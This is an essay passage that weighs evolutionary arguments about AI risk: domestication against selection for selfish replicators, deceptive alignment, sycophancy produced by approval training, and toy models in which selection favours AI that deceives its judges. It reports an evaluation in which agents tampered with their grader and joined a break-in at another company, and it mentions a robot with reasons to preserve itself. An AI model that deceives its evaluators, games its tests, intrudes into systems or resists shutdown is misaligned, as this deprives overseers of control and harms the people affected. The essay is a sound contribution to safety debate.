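The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, answer Hendrycks with the same biology. Hendrycks relied on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which require that individuals vary, that some variants leave more offspring, and that offspring resemble their parents. AI systems may well meet these conditions, but so do dogs, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI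 systems to build, copy and withdraw, so these systems are domesticated, and selection will favour whatever those people want.

They add that breeders' preferences already explain a spaniel's floppy ears, so they find it pointless to describe the spaniel's genes as cunningly manipulating humans with them.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated system can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. They agree with Hendrycks about what could happen if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

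In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no drive to survive or dominate. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, and they have evolved internal checks that stand in for natural selection, such as the bitter taste that makes a bird spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Language models produce text for people and take their goals from users' requests. Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that a system that tried to work out the best means to a fixed goal would face more possibilities than any computer could examine.

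Heylighen is probably right that a language model hasn't inherited hunger or a fear of death. But Dennett's robot hadn't either, and it still had reasons to look after itself. A system also doesn't need to find the best possible plan to work out that it can't finish a task after somebody has switched it off.

The domestication argument has the same limit. It gives a reason to doubt that AI systems will evolve into selfish replicators while people control their copying, but it doesn't remove the problem of proxies. Selection to please users can even create that problem, because training on users' approval can't easily separate what helps people from what makes them say they have been helped. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training often rewarded chatbots for flattering people. They think the result was something like a squirrel's urge to hide nuts, which can do harm when a chatbot flatters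 a user who is becoming psychotic.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever system might hide its selfishness from its breeders. They reply that the system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks was trying to prove. This is a fair answer to a theory about how selfishness evolves, but it doesn't answer Hubinger and colleagues, whose deceptive system needs only a lasting goal that training produced by accident, such as reaching corner B.

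### Competition between machines

People who fear AI systems as replicators doubt that the people breeding them will stay in control. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* says that fruit flies can change measurably in fewer than ten generations, and that AI systems could change faster. It adds that researchers used to speak of designing these systems and now speak of steering them.

Breeders can also select for a bad trait without meaning to. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. If a system gains from both being useful and deceiving the people who judge it, selection in the model favours both traits, even though people are only choosing the systems that seem best. Suppose one line of systems scores 5 for usefulness, and another scores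 4 for usefulness and 2 for deception. If each line grows in proportion to its total score, the ratio of the deceptive line to the other grows by a factor of 6/5 each generation, or about sixfold over ten generations.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people even when this reduces their own copying. They take up Butler's suggestion that machines would treat us kindly because they depended on us. They argue that dependence isn't enough, because a selfish line of systems may benefit from a thriving human population without contributing to it. Selection would favour helping only if it gave the systems that help an advantage.

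They found one in shared accidents. Copies of the same system may all fail together, and then people can choose which to restore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helpful copies double in a normal year and selfish ones triple, but that every fifth year a fault wipes out all of them and people restore only the helpful ones. If a share *s* of a line's copies are helpful, the line grows over five years by a factor of

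**(3 − s)⁴ × s**

This factor is zero if no copies help, 16 if all do, and about 20 if 60 per cent do, so selection favours a line in which most copies help, but not all. If people restored every copy whether or not it helped, the factor would be (3 − s)⁴, which is largest, at 81, when no copies help. The advantage of helping also disappears if the systems learn to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao add that checking which systems have been helpful takes effort, so people may leave it to one another until nobody does it.

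These models depend heavily on their assumptions, and neither is evidence that such evolution is under way. They do show that people have to maintain domestication, and that it works only as well as people can judge the systems they breed.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance at well-defined tasks, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges. But a system can attack an objective test too. Lo and Zhao cite an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their activity on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Around 700 of them took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. The agents didn't need a long line of selfish ancestors to do this, so the evaluation supports the fear about vehicles more than the fear about replicators.
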